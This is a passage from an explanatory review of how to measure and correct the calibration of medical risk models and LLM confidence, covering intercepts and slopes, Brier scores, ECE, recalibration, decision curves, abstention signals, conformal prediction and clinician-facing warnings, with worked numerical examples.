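The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when researchers fix *b* at 1 and estimate only *a*. It shows whether the stated risks are too low overall (a positive intercept) or too high (a negative one). If they also estimated *b*, *a* would describe only patients with a stated risk of 50%, for whom logit(*p*) is zero. Published papers sometimes misinterpret the sign. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, for example, describes an intercept above 0 as overestimation, when the equation implies underestimation.

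*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses as an example ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. In a group of 894 women, its AUROC was very good, at 0.91. But 434 of the women had cancer, 23% more than the stated risks implied, and the calibration intercept was 0.81. Adding 0.81 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a woman with a stated risk of 10% had a real risk of roughly 20%. This error matters because experts often recommend 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery.

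The calibration slope is the value of *b* when researchers estimate *a* and *b* together. A slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too extreme. For example, if *b* is 0.63 and *a* is 0, the disease is present in 80% of patients with a stated risk of 90% and in 20% of patients with a stated risk of 10%. The usual cause is overfitting, in which a complicated model trained on too few patients learns coincidences in their data. A model for blocked coronary arteries had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its intercept was −1.04, so its risks were also too high on average. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its risks was about right.

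Moderate calibration means that among patients with a stated risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have the disease, and likewise for every other stated risk. Someone who cannot check a recommendation needs moderate calibration to take "30%" at face value. A calibration intercept of 0 and slope of 1 do not guarantee it, because the fitted line can have these values even when the stated risks are too high in one part of the range and too low in another.

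Strong calibration requires the stated risk to be right for every combination of the characteristics the model uses, such as 62-year-old women with diabetes and normal blood pressure. Van Calster and colleagues call this utopian, and no dataset has enough patients with each combination to check it.

### Curves and scores

Researchers test moderate calibration with a calibration curve, which plots the share of patients who have the disease against the stated risk. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Where the curve runs below the diagonal, the stated risks are too high. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without for a precise curve. Errors in the reference standard also make the curve less reliable.

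The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome, counted as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. If a patient's true risk is *r* and the stated risk is *p*, the expected contribution to the score is *r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)². The first term reflects how uncertain the outcome is, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong risk. Since the second term is smallest when *p* equals *r*, a developer cannot expect to improve the score by exaggerating or hedging.

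In the example above, the original system has a Brier score of 0.079 and the doubled version 0.100. A program that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 10% would score 0.090, so the doubled version does worse than giving every patient the same risk, even though it ranks patients well. Brier scores are comparable only on the same patients, because they depend on prevalence. If half of the patients were ill, a program that gave everyone the average risk would score 0.25.

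Studies of LLMs more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). The event is usually that the model's answer is right, and the probability is its confidence in that answer. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. For 100 invented answers:

| Average confidence in bin | Answers | Correct | Gap |
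|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 20 | 13 (65%) | 0 points |
| 85% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 15 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.12.

Grouping answers into bins by confidence can make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated. Suppose one bin covers confidences from 60% to 80%. Of the 50 answers given with 62% confidence, 39 (78%) are right, and of the 50 given with 78% confidence, 31 (62%) are right. Average confidence and accuracy across the bin are both 70%, so the measured error is zero, even though confidence is off by 16 points in each group. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only reduce the measured error.

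Sampling noise has the opposite effect and raises the measured ECE. If a model is right exactly 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, confidence and accuracy will still differ by an average of 11 points in a bin of ten such answers, purely by chance. With 1,000 answers, the gap shrinks to about 1 point. Larger studies therefore tend to report a lower ECE for the same model, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out.

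LLMs make the problem worse because their stated probabilities take only a few values. According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2's stated confidence clusters at values such as 90, 95 and 100, and its ECE on one set of questions changed by about 13% (relative) with 20 bins instead of 10. Bins with equal numbers of answers reduce the bias, but ECE has a deeper limitation that no choice of bins fixes. It ignores discrimination, so the program that gives everyone a risk of 10% has an ECE of zero.

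### Recalibration

If a system ranks patients well but states the wrong risks, developers can often correct the risks without changing the system. They estimate a formula that converts the stated risks into more accurate ones, using known outcomes from patients whose data did not go into building the system.

The simplest repair adds a constant to the log odds of every risk, using the calibration intercept. This corrects the average but not the spread. A fuller repair uses both *a* and *b* from the logistic model. Machine learning researchers use almost the same method under the name Platt scaling. Applied to the doubled version, the two repairs give:

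| Real risk | Doubled version | Intercept only | Intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| 30% | 60% | 34% | 31% |

Changing only the intercept corrects the total number of predicted cases but leaves the highest predicted risks too high and the others too low. Adjusting the slope as well (here to 0.82) removes most of the remaining error. Some error is left because doubling a probability is not a linear change in log odds.

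Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that newer, larger image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. One likely reason is that a network that already classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. A common correction for neural networks is temperature scaling, which divides the logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) by a single number *T*. With two possible answers and a *T* of 2, a probability of 95% becomes 81% and one of 5% becomes 19%, while 50% stays the same. With two answers, temperature scaling is the same as changing the slope to 1/*T* and leaving the intercept at zero, so it can correct overconfidence but not a tendency to overestimate everyone's risk.

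Methods that estimate fewer numbers need less data, but estimating even the intercept takes more than a handful of cases. If a hospital had 200 patients like those in the example, 20 of them ill, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept would extend about 0.5 on either side of the estimate, so the corrected odds could be wrong by a factor of about 1.7. With a large sample, developers can re-estimate the weight of every predictor, as researchers did for the coronary model in Innsbruck. The patients in the sample must also resemble those the system will be used on, because a system can lose its calibration when it moves to another hospital.

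*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) gives an example with an LLM, though the task was to forecast whether cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek's model gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from predicting the average completion rate for every trial. Platt scaling improved the model's score to 0.148.

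None of these methods improves the ranking of patients unless developers re-estimate the predictors' weights. They can also make a system look worse on ordinary measures. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its Brier score improved but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell noticeably. The corrected risks put more women above the threshold, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, but a 10% threshold makes sense only if the missed cancer is much worse.

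### From probabilities to decisions

Net benefit takes that difference into account. It starts from the threshold probability *pt*, which *Decision curve analysis* defines as the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene. Someone who would operate at a risk of 10% but not below it is willing to operate on nine healthy people to treat one ill person. For them, an unnecessary operation does one-ninth as much harm as a necessary one does good. In general, the ratio is *pt*/(1 − *pt*), and the net benefit for *n* patients is

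Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

where TP is the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives.

Suppose a system assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. At a threshold of 10%, it flags 80 of the ill and 200 of the healthy. Its net benefit is 80/1,000 − (200/1,000) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.058. This is as good as finding 58 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Treating everyone would give 100/1,000 − (900/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0, and treating no one always gives 0, so the system is better than either policy at this threshold.

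Net benefit also shows which setting is better in the first section's example, where lowering a system's threshold raised its true positives from 80 to 95 and its false positives from 90 to 270. The original setting is better for someone who would act at a risk of 10% (a net benefit of 0.070 against 0.065), while the more sensitive setting is better for someone who would act at 5% (0.081 against 0.075).

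*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows how a system's comparison with treating everyone or treating no one depends on calibration. The system is better than treating no one if the share of flagged patients who are ill is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if the share of unflagged patients who are ill is below it. In the example with 280 flags, these shares are 29% and 3% and the threshold is 10%, so the system is better than both.

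A system that misstates risks can fail these tests. The table gives the net benefit of the original system and the doubled version at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Original system | Doubled version | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.025 | −0.013 | −0.125 |
| 40% | 0 | −0.033 | −0.500 |

At a treatment threshold of 10%, doubling the risks does no harm because it moves nobody across the threshold. At 20%, the doubled version also flags the 300 patients whose real risk is 10%, and following its advice becomes worse than treating no one. Underestimating risks leaves patients untreated who should have been treated. Hoessly cites a proof that a system with moderate calibration never does worse on average than treating everyone or no one, whatever the threshold. This is the best argument for insisting on a calibration curve when a person cannot check individual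 recommendations.

A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, since people disagree about when to act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling its axes "benefit" and "preference". For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, and the model was better than treating everyone or treating no one across that range. At 10%, however, its advantage was small. The published counts give a net benefit of 0.443, against 0.428 for giving every woman the more extensive surgery. About half of the women had cancer, so treating everyone was hard to beat at such a low threshold, despite the model's AUROC of 0.91.

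Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if its threshold does not reflect the real harms and benefits of the intervention. Net benefit also depends on the assumption that the intervention helps people who have the disease, which an accuracy study cannot show.

### How well LLMs' confidence matches their accuracy

An LLM can express confidence in at least two ways. A user can ask it for a number, known as stated or verbalised confidence. Software can read the token probability, which is the probability the model gave to the words or letters of its answer as it generated them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that either can be well calibrated when the other is not, and that users see only the generated text.

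*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probability on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination. Nine models from 2024 or earlier each gave a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100, even for models that got about 40% of the questions wrong. The AUROC, here the probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.70 to 0.87 for token probability.

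GPT-4o was the best model on both measures, and its average calibration was also good. But it got 89% of the questions right, so a confidence of 89% on every question would have given a Brier score of about 0.098. Its stated confidence scored 0.10 and its token probability 0.09, so its stated confidence was no more informative overall than its average accuracy. Recalibration would help little with the weakest models. Their stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so the corrected figure for every question would be close to the model's average accuracy.

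More recent models do better. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) gave six LLMs 2,000 medical examination questions and asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
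| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but more overconfident, so a user who relies on the stated probabilities might reasonably prefer Claude. However, the questions came from a public set that some models may have seen in training, so the models may be less accurate but no less confident on new patients.

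Deciding what a patient should do next is harder. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 135 decisions from 62 cases, with their step-by-step reasoning turned off or minimised. For each decision, the models assigned probabilities to four actions: urgent care, non-urgent care, self-care or asking for more information. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.133 for DeepSeek Flash to 0.317 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT Sol was best at choosing actions. Jev, a model built to output probabilities, had the lowest Brier score but came fourth at choosing actions, though 62 cases are too few to be confident about the order.

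You and colleagues also tested a baseline that gave every patient the same probabilities, based on how common each action was in other cases. Its ECE was 0.009, far lower than any model's, but its Brier score was 0.730, worse than Jev's 0.610 and only slightly better than the 0.750 from giving each action a probability of 25%. An ECE reported without a measure of discrimination can therefore be misleading.

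The advantage of token probabilities may not carry over from examinations to ordinary consultations. In a multiple-choice question, the answer is one letter. When a model names a diagnosis in its own words, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability although they mean the same thing, so a low token probability may reflect uncertainty about wording. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 ways of measuring confidence on free-text diagnosis. Some methods based on stated confidence did better than the alternatives on two sets of doctor–patient dialogues but clearly worse on cases adapted from licensing questions. The study measured how well confidence tracked accuracy, not whether the probabilities were right.

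Whether token probability or stated confidence performs better can depend on the text that precedes the answer when the token probability is measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each model's answer the same and changed only the text before it. On general questions, the average AUROC of the token probability rose from 0.568 after a bare question to 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence fell between the two, at 0.702. On ECE, changing the preceding text changed which measure did better in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

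Clinicians often cannot get token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither provided these probabilities at the time. They also expect models that reason at length to be harder to assess, because the final answer letter is only the last of many steps.

A smaller model trained for one task may be easier to calibrate. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), three LLMs looking for errors in scan reports had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.085 and 0.185, calculated from token probabilities. Most of the small specialist models had an ECE of about 0.03 without recalibration.

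### Good averages and badly served groups

A system can have a perfect calibration curve and still give every patient the wrong risk. In the first table, 200 patients have a stated risk of 30%, and 60 of them are ill. Suppose half are under 50 and half are older, with 15 ill in the younger half and 45 in the older half. The stated 30% is right for the whole group, but the real risk is 15% for the younger patients and 45% for the older ones. A doctor who treats patients with a risk of at least 20% would treat all the younger patients even though their real risk is lower than that, and one who uses a threshold of 40% would leave all the older patients untreated even though their real risk is higher.

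Boie and colleagues found that calibration differed widely between medical specialties. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Some of this error is due to chance, because there were only 100 questions per specialty. With that many questions, a perfectly calibrated model that was right about 90% of the time, with its answers spread evenly over three bins, would have an ECE of about 0.04. The result for skin disease is therefore compatible with nearly perfect calibration, but chance is unlikely to explain the result for social and preventive medicine.

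Language can matter even more. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on general knowledge questions in English and several African languages. In the African languages, the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two measures were about equally well calibrated. A developer who tested only in English would see no reason to prefer token probability, and a nurse using the system in an African language would get stated confidence, the worse measure, by default.

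The remedy is to draw a separate calibration curve for each group that might differ, as the malnutrition study did by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance. But Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* that studies predicting tumour markers from tissue slides seldom give calibration by subgroup.

Calibration is hardest to check in small groups. If a group makes up 5% of patients and 10% of its members have the disease, researchers need records from about 40,000 patients to find 200 cases in that group. With fewer cases, they can still estimate a calibration intercept and slope, or at least compare the number of cases the system predicted with the number that occurred.

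## Flagging the individual recommendations most likely to be wrong

Even a well-calibrated system is wrong about some patients, and an accurate probability of 80% doesn't show which ones. Developers can limit the harm by having the system abstain when an error is likely, either by withholding a recommendation or by passing the case to a person.

Deciding when to abstain requires a doubt signal, a number that tends to be higher for wrong recommendations than for right ones. This signal can be based on the model's stated confidence or token probability, but both come from the model that may have made the mistake. Other signals compare the model's answer with, for example, its answers on other runs, another model's answer, medical guidelines or the patients in its training data.

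### Answering fewer cases

Researchers test a doubt signal by ranking past cases from least to most doubtful, then counting the errors that remain as they withhold more of the doubtful cases. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 150 of them wrong, and a signal sorts all 1,000 into five groups of 200.

| Group | Errors in the group | Share answered if the system stops here | Error rate among answers |
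|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least doubtful) | 2 | 20% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 20 | 60% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 80% | 8.8% |
| 5 (most doubtful) | 80 | 100% | 15.0% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives a curve that a hospital can use to choose how many cases the system answers. If the hospital would accept one error in 20 answers, the system can answer 60% of cases. A useless signal would give a flat line at 15%, because withholding cases at random leaves the error rate unchanged. The AUROC summarises in one number how well the signal separates wrong recommendations from right ones.

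Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested such a rule on 551 simulated consultations built from hospital records. One LLM played the patient, and another asked questions, ordered tests and chose a diagnosis. The second LLM was wrong in 52 cases. The rule let it answer 272 cases, and 3 of those answers were wrong. That is an error rate of 1.1%, though with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 3.2%. The rule passed on the other 279 cases, which contained the remaining 49 errors. Passing on the same number at random would have left about 26 errors among the answers.

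Passing a case on helps only if the person who receives it does better than the AI would have. The LLM was right in 230 of the 279 cases it passed on, or 82%. Overall accuracy would rise from 90.6% to 94.4% if clinicians diagnosed those cases afresh and were right 90% of the time, but would fall to 84.3% if they were right 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues only simulated the handover, so their study doesn't show which is more likely.

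CoDoC, a program for medical images that Google DeepMind and its partners published in 2023, took the clinician's accuracy into account. It learned from past cases which AI scores were associated with the clinician being right more often than the AI, and it passed only cases with those scores to the clinician. Zhang and colleagues' rule is based only on the AI's uncertainty. In a clinic with no specialist, such a rule returns the hardest cases to the person who needed help with them, so it is useful there mainly as a reason to order another test or refer the patient.

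### Asking the same model again

Zhang and colleagues used disagreement between repeated runs as their doubt signal. LLMs choose their words partly at random, so a second run on the same patient can produce a different diagnosis. They ran each consultation five times, converted the diagnoses into numerical vectors and measured how similar the vectors were. The LLM answered only if the similarity was at least 0.90. This signal had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for token probability.

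Agreement between runs also reflected accuracy better than token probability did when information was missing. In a second experiment, the researchers withheld the initial history from the LLM playing the patient, which could then give unreliable answers. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and agreement between runs also fell sharply. Token probability hardly changed overall, and in pneumonia cases it rose even though accuracy had fallen.

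Comparing free-text answers takes some care, because the wording can differ when the diagnosis doesn't. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. They asked a model the same question ten times and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, which a language model decided. The semantic entropy is then

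H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where, in the simpler of two versions, *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose that for the tired patient with sore joints, six answers mean lupus, three mean rheumatoid arthritis and one means an underactive thyroid. The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.39.

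Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for a version that counted different wordings as different answers. Most of the questions were general knowledge, and the models date from 2023.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. A model that has learned a misconception will repeat it every time, so the entropy of its answers will be zero.

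A model can repeat most of its errors each time it is asked the same question. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* put each question to five models five times. Depending on the model, 94.6% to 98.0% of questions got the same answer every time. Even in diagnosis, their best subject, the models were wrong 14% of the time on average, so disagreement between runs could have flagged fewer than a third of their errors.

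The value of repetition also varies between models. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* reports that for Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation between agreement and accuracy rose from 0.35 with five repetitions to about 0.5 with 15. GPT-4o showed no significant correlation at any number of repetitions.

Zhang and colleagues' results were weaker on a second set of cases, taken from published case reports, where the signal's AUROC was 0.72. Under the strictest useful rule, the LLM answered 32% of cases with 89.9% accuracy, so about one in ten of its most consistent diagnoses was wrong. In one of these errors, the LLM diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. Some of the apparent errors were faults in the reference standard. The LLM repeatedly diagnosed epiploic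 appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, in a patient whose radiology report supported it, but the hospital's coding system had no code for that condition and the record listed diverticulitis.

Five runs take about five times as much computing as one. In the main experiment, using ten runs instead of five raised accuracy among the answered cases from 98.9% to 99.6% but lowered the share answered from 49% to 46%. The threshold doesn't carry over to other set-ups, so a hospital has to set it using its own system and cases. When the researchers changed only the program that turned diagnoses into vectors, a threshold of 0.85 let through 74% of cases instead of 63%, with no gain in accuracy.

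### Asking a different model

Comparing answers with a second model may reveal an error that the first repeats every time. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), when GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed on a diagnosis, they were right 91.3% of the time on a dataset with several kinds of patient data and 77.6% of the time on one with a single kind. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a version that takes less computation, in which the second model reads the first model's answer instead of writing its own. The second model assigns a probability to the answer's words, and a low probability flags a likely error.

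Both methods depend on the models making different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models that judge the same statements are wrong together:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the models' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time and the model that checks it is wrong 10% of the time.

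| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Share of the system's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5% | 0% |

The accuracy of the two models is the same in every row, but the check ranges from excellent to worthless. Someone who sees only that the models agree cannot tell which row applies.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 publicly downloadable models. They used classifiers to detect, from each model's internal activity, whether it treated a statement as true. The error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. However, the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (9.8%), and with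 another type of classifier it was higher (8.9% versus 8.4%). Individual models' accuracy mattered more than their family. The statements were not medical, but the result fits Kohli's finding that nine LLM graders were worth about two independent votes.

### Critics and checks against sources

A second model can act as a critic, reading the case and looking for faults in the first model's diagnosis instead of giving its own. Zhang and colleagues' system was 87.1% accurate with a critic and 88.4% accurate without one. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), an LLM that looked for factual errors in medical text agreed with expert reviewers better than the first human annotators did, but when it disagreed with the experts, it had usually missed an error. The first model's written reasoning also may not show a critic how that model reached its answer, because frontier models increasingly solve hard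 problems without visible reasoning (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

A critic is more likely to catch errors if it can consult sources the first model didn't use. The web-searching program that Farrow and colleagues tested caught most planted errors, though it also flagged many unaltered answers.

*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) uses medical guidelines instead of an open search. The software built a profile of each disease from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on lung disease, and physicians reviewed the profiles. Each profile lists the disease's typical features, the findings for and against it, the diseases that resemble it, the tests needed and the conditions for diagnosing it. When an LLM proposes a disease, VeriDx compares the LLM's reasoning with the profile and marks each requirement as satisfied, unresolved or violated.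 For example, if the LLM proposes a blood clot in the lung and nobody has ordered a scan, the imaging requirement is unresolved. VeriDx can then add a test or an overlooked disease to the LLM's plan, but it can remove a diagnosis only if there is explicit evidence against it.

Cao and Chen tested VeriDx on 188 difficult lung cases, revealing the information in three stages. With VeriDx, GPT-5.5's score for the final diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.71 out of 1, and its score for planning tests rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Without the disease profiles, the final diagnosis score was 0.62, so the profiles account for most of that gain. But an LLM assigned the scores, and this method has the weaknesses described in the section on reference standards. VeriDx also relies on an LLM to extract claims from the reasoning, and any misreading affects the verdict.

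These scores show that VeriDx improves an LLM's work, but not how often a diagnosis with an unresolved requirement is wrong. A hospital would need to know that before using the marks to decide which cases to withhold. Unlike an agreement score, though, an unresolved requirement shows a nurse practitioner what to do next.

### Patients unlike those in the training data

All of these signals can be reassuring even when the patient is unlike any in the system's training data. A separate test can check for such patients before the system answers. Typically, software converts the new patient's scan or record into a vector and measures its distance from the nearest training cases. If that distance is greater than almost all of the distances between training cases, the software flags the patient as unfamiliar.

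The test measures how unfamiliar a case is, not whether the recommendation is wrong. A new scanner may change the look of every image without affecting the diagnosis, and the software will then flag every patient. A rare disease can produce ordinary-looking blood results, and the software will then miss the patients who have it.

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* describes a way to separate the effects of equipment from those of patients. The researchers trained an AI on prostate biopsies digitised with one make of scanner, then tested it on 449 slides digitised with both that scanner and another make. Because the slides were the same, any difference in the results had to come from the scanner. The researchers used this test to see whether conformal prediction, a more general method for expressing uncertainty, could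 detect a change of scanner.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a list that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model that gives each diagnosis a score. The procedure, which *Distribution-informed Efficient Conformal Prediction for Full Ranking* (2026) sets out in general form, has four steps:

1. Take *n* patients with known diagnoses who played no part in building the system.
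2. Score how badly the model did on each patient, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. Put the scores in order from smallest to largest and find the one ranked ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where *α* is the error rate the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than that threshold.

With 100 patients and an *α* of 0.1, the rank is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For example, if the model gives 55% to lupus, 25% to rheumatoid arthritis, 12% to fibromyalgia and 8% to everything else, the list is lupus and rheumatoid arthritis.

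This works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 100 held-out patients, the score of the new patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of 101 places in the order. The probability that it is among the first 91 is therefore 91/101, or just over 90%. This holds even if the model is poor, but the lists will then be long.

This guarantee, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls marginal coverage, holds on average across patients but not necessarily for any individual patient. Suppose 90% of patients have common diseases and 10% have rare ones. Lists that contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of the first group but only 45% of the second still meet the 90% target. Developers can set a separate threshold for each disease, but this requires enough held-out patients with each one.

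Lists with only one diagnosis can be right less than 90% of the time even when 90% of all lists contain the correct diagnosis. For example, if half of the lists have one diagnosis and 84% of those are correct, while 96% of the longer lists contain the correct diagnosis, the average is 90%. A hospital that plans to act on short lists and review long ones has to measure the accuracy of the short ones separately.

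The average also depends on which held-out patients the developers happened to get. With 100 patients, a system designed for 90% coverage will usually have true coverage between about 84% and 95%. With 1,000, the usual range is 88% to 92%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 for most purposes.

A more serious problem is that the argument about the 101 places no longer applies when new patients differ from the held-out ones. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, built five models for chronic kidney disease on records from an Indian hospital and tested them on 97 patients in Boston. Coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%, against a target of 90%. The lists did not get longer to reflect the greater uncertainty. One model gave a single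 answer for 99% of the Boston patients and was wrong for about three-quarters of them. This was an extreme test, since the Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 inputs and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data.

Smaller changes do less damage, but that damage can fall on the patients who most need help. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, coverage was close to the target on images from the original source but too low on two outside datasets. On one of them, the failures were concentrated in cases of severe eye disease.

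*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tests abstention in the same situation. On images from other devices, coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2%. The system abstained more often, as it should, accepting 12% of cases instead of 32%, but the error rate among accepted cases still rose from about 2% to 7%.

The remedy is to recalculate the threshold with patients from the new setting. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* did this with 1,000 blood-cell images from an outside dataset and got coverage of 90.2% on another 1,000, against a target of 90%. That requires 1,000 correct labels from the new setting, which a small clinic is unlikely to have.

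### What clinicians do with a warning

The system can also show clinicians a doubt signal as a warning beside the recommendation. Qazi and colleagues, who had shown that flawed advice lowers physicians' scores, tested such a warning in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They asked 72 physicians trained in AI to diagnose six fictitious patients. The physicians could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the patients. Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light warning for each case.

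Three LLMs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated their confidence in the advice, and the average rating set the colour. In the design that Qazi and colleagues registered, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100% and orange in between. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

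The result is an average over all six patients, so it doesn't show what physicians did when the light was wrong. A misleading green light could make them less careful. Suppose a clinician normally corrects 30% of an AI's errors. With a light that flags 70% of the errors, the clinician corrects 40% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the rest. The overall correction rate is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 31%, hardly better than without the light.

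Errors were probably also easier for the light to flag in the trial than they would be in a clinic. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the model that had given the advice, but the errors came from the researchers, so GPT-5.1 was not especially likely to share them. When GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, it may well rate the mistaken advice highly, and the other two models may make the same mistake.

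Physicians in the trial saw both ChatGPT's overall accuracy and the traffic light, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Another experiment suggests that most of the effect came from the traffic light. In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing how it had performed on past cases similar to the current one did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

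Such a record draws on outcomes instead of another model's output, so it can reveal an error that every model shares. But it needs enough similar patients whose diagnoses were later confirmed, and there may be none for a rare disease or a newly opened clinic.

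## Validating a system on new patient populations

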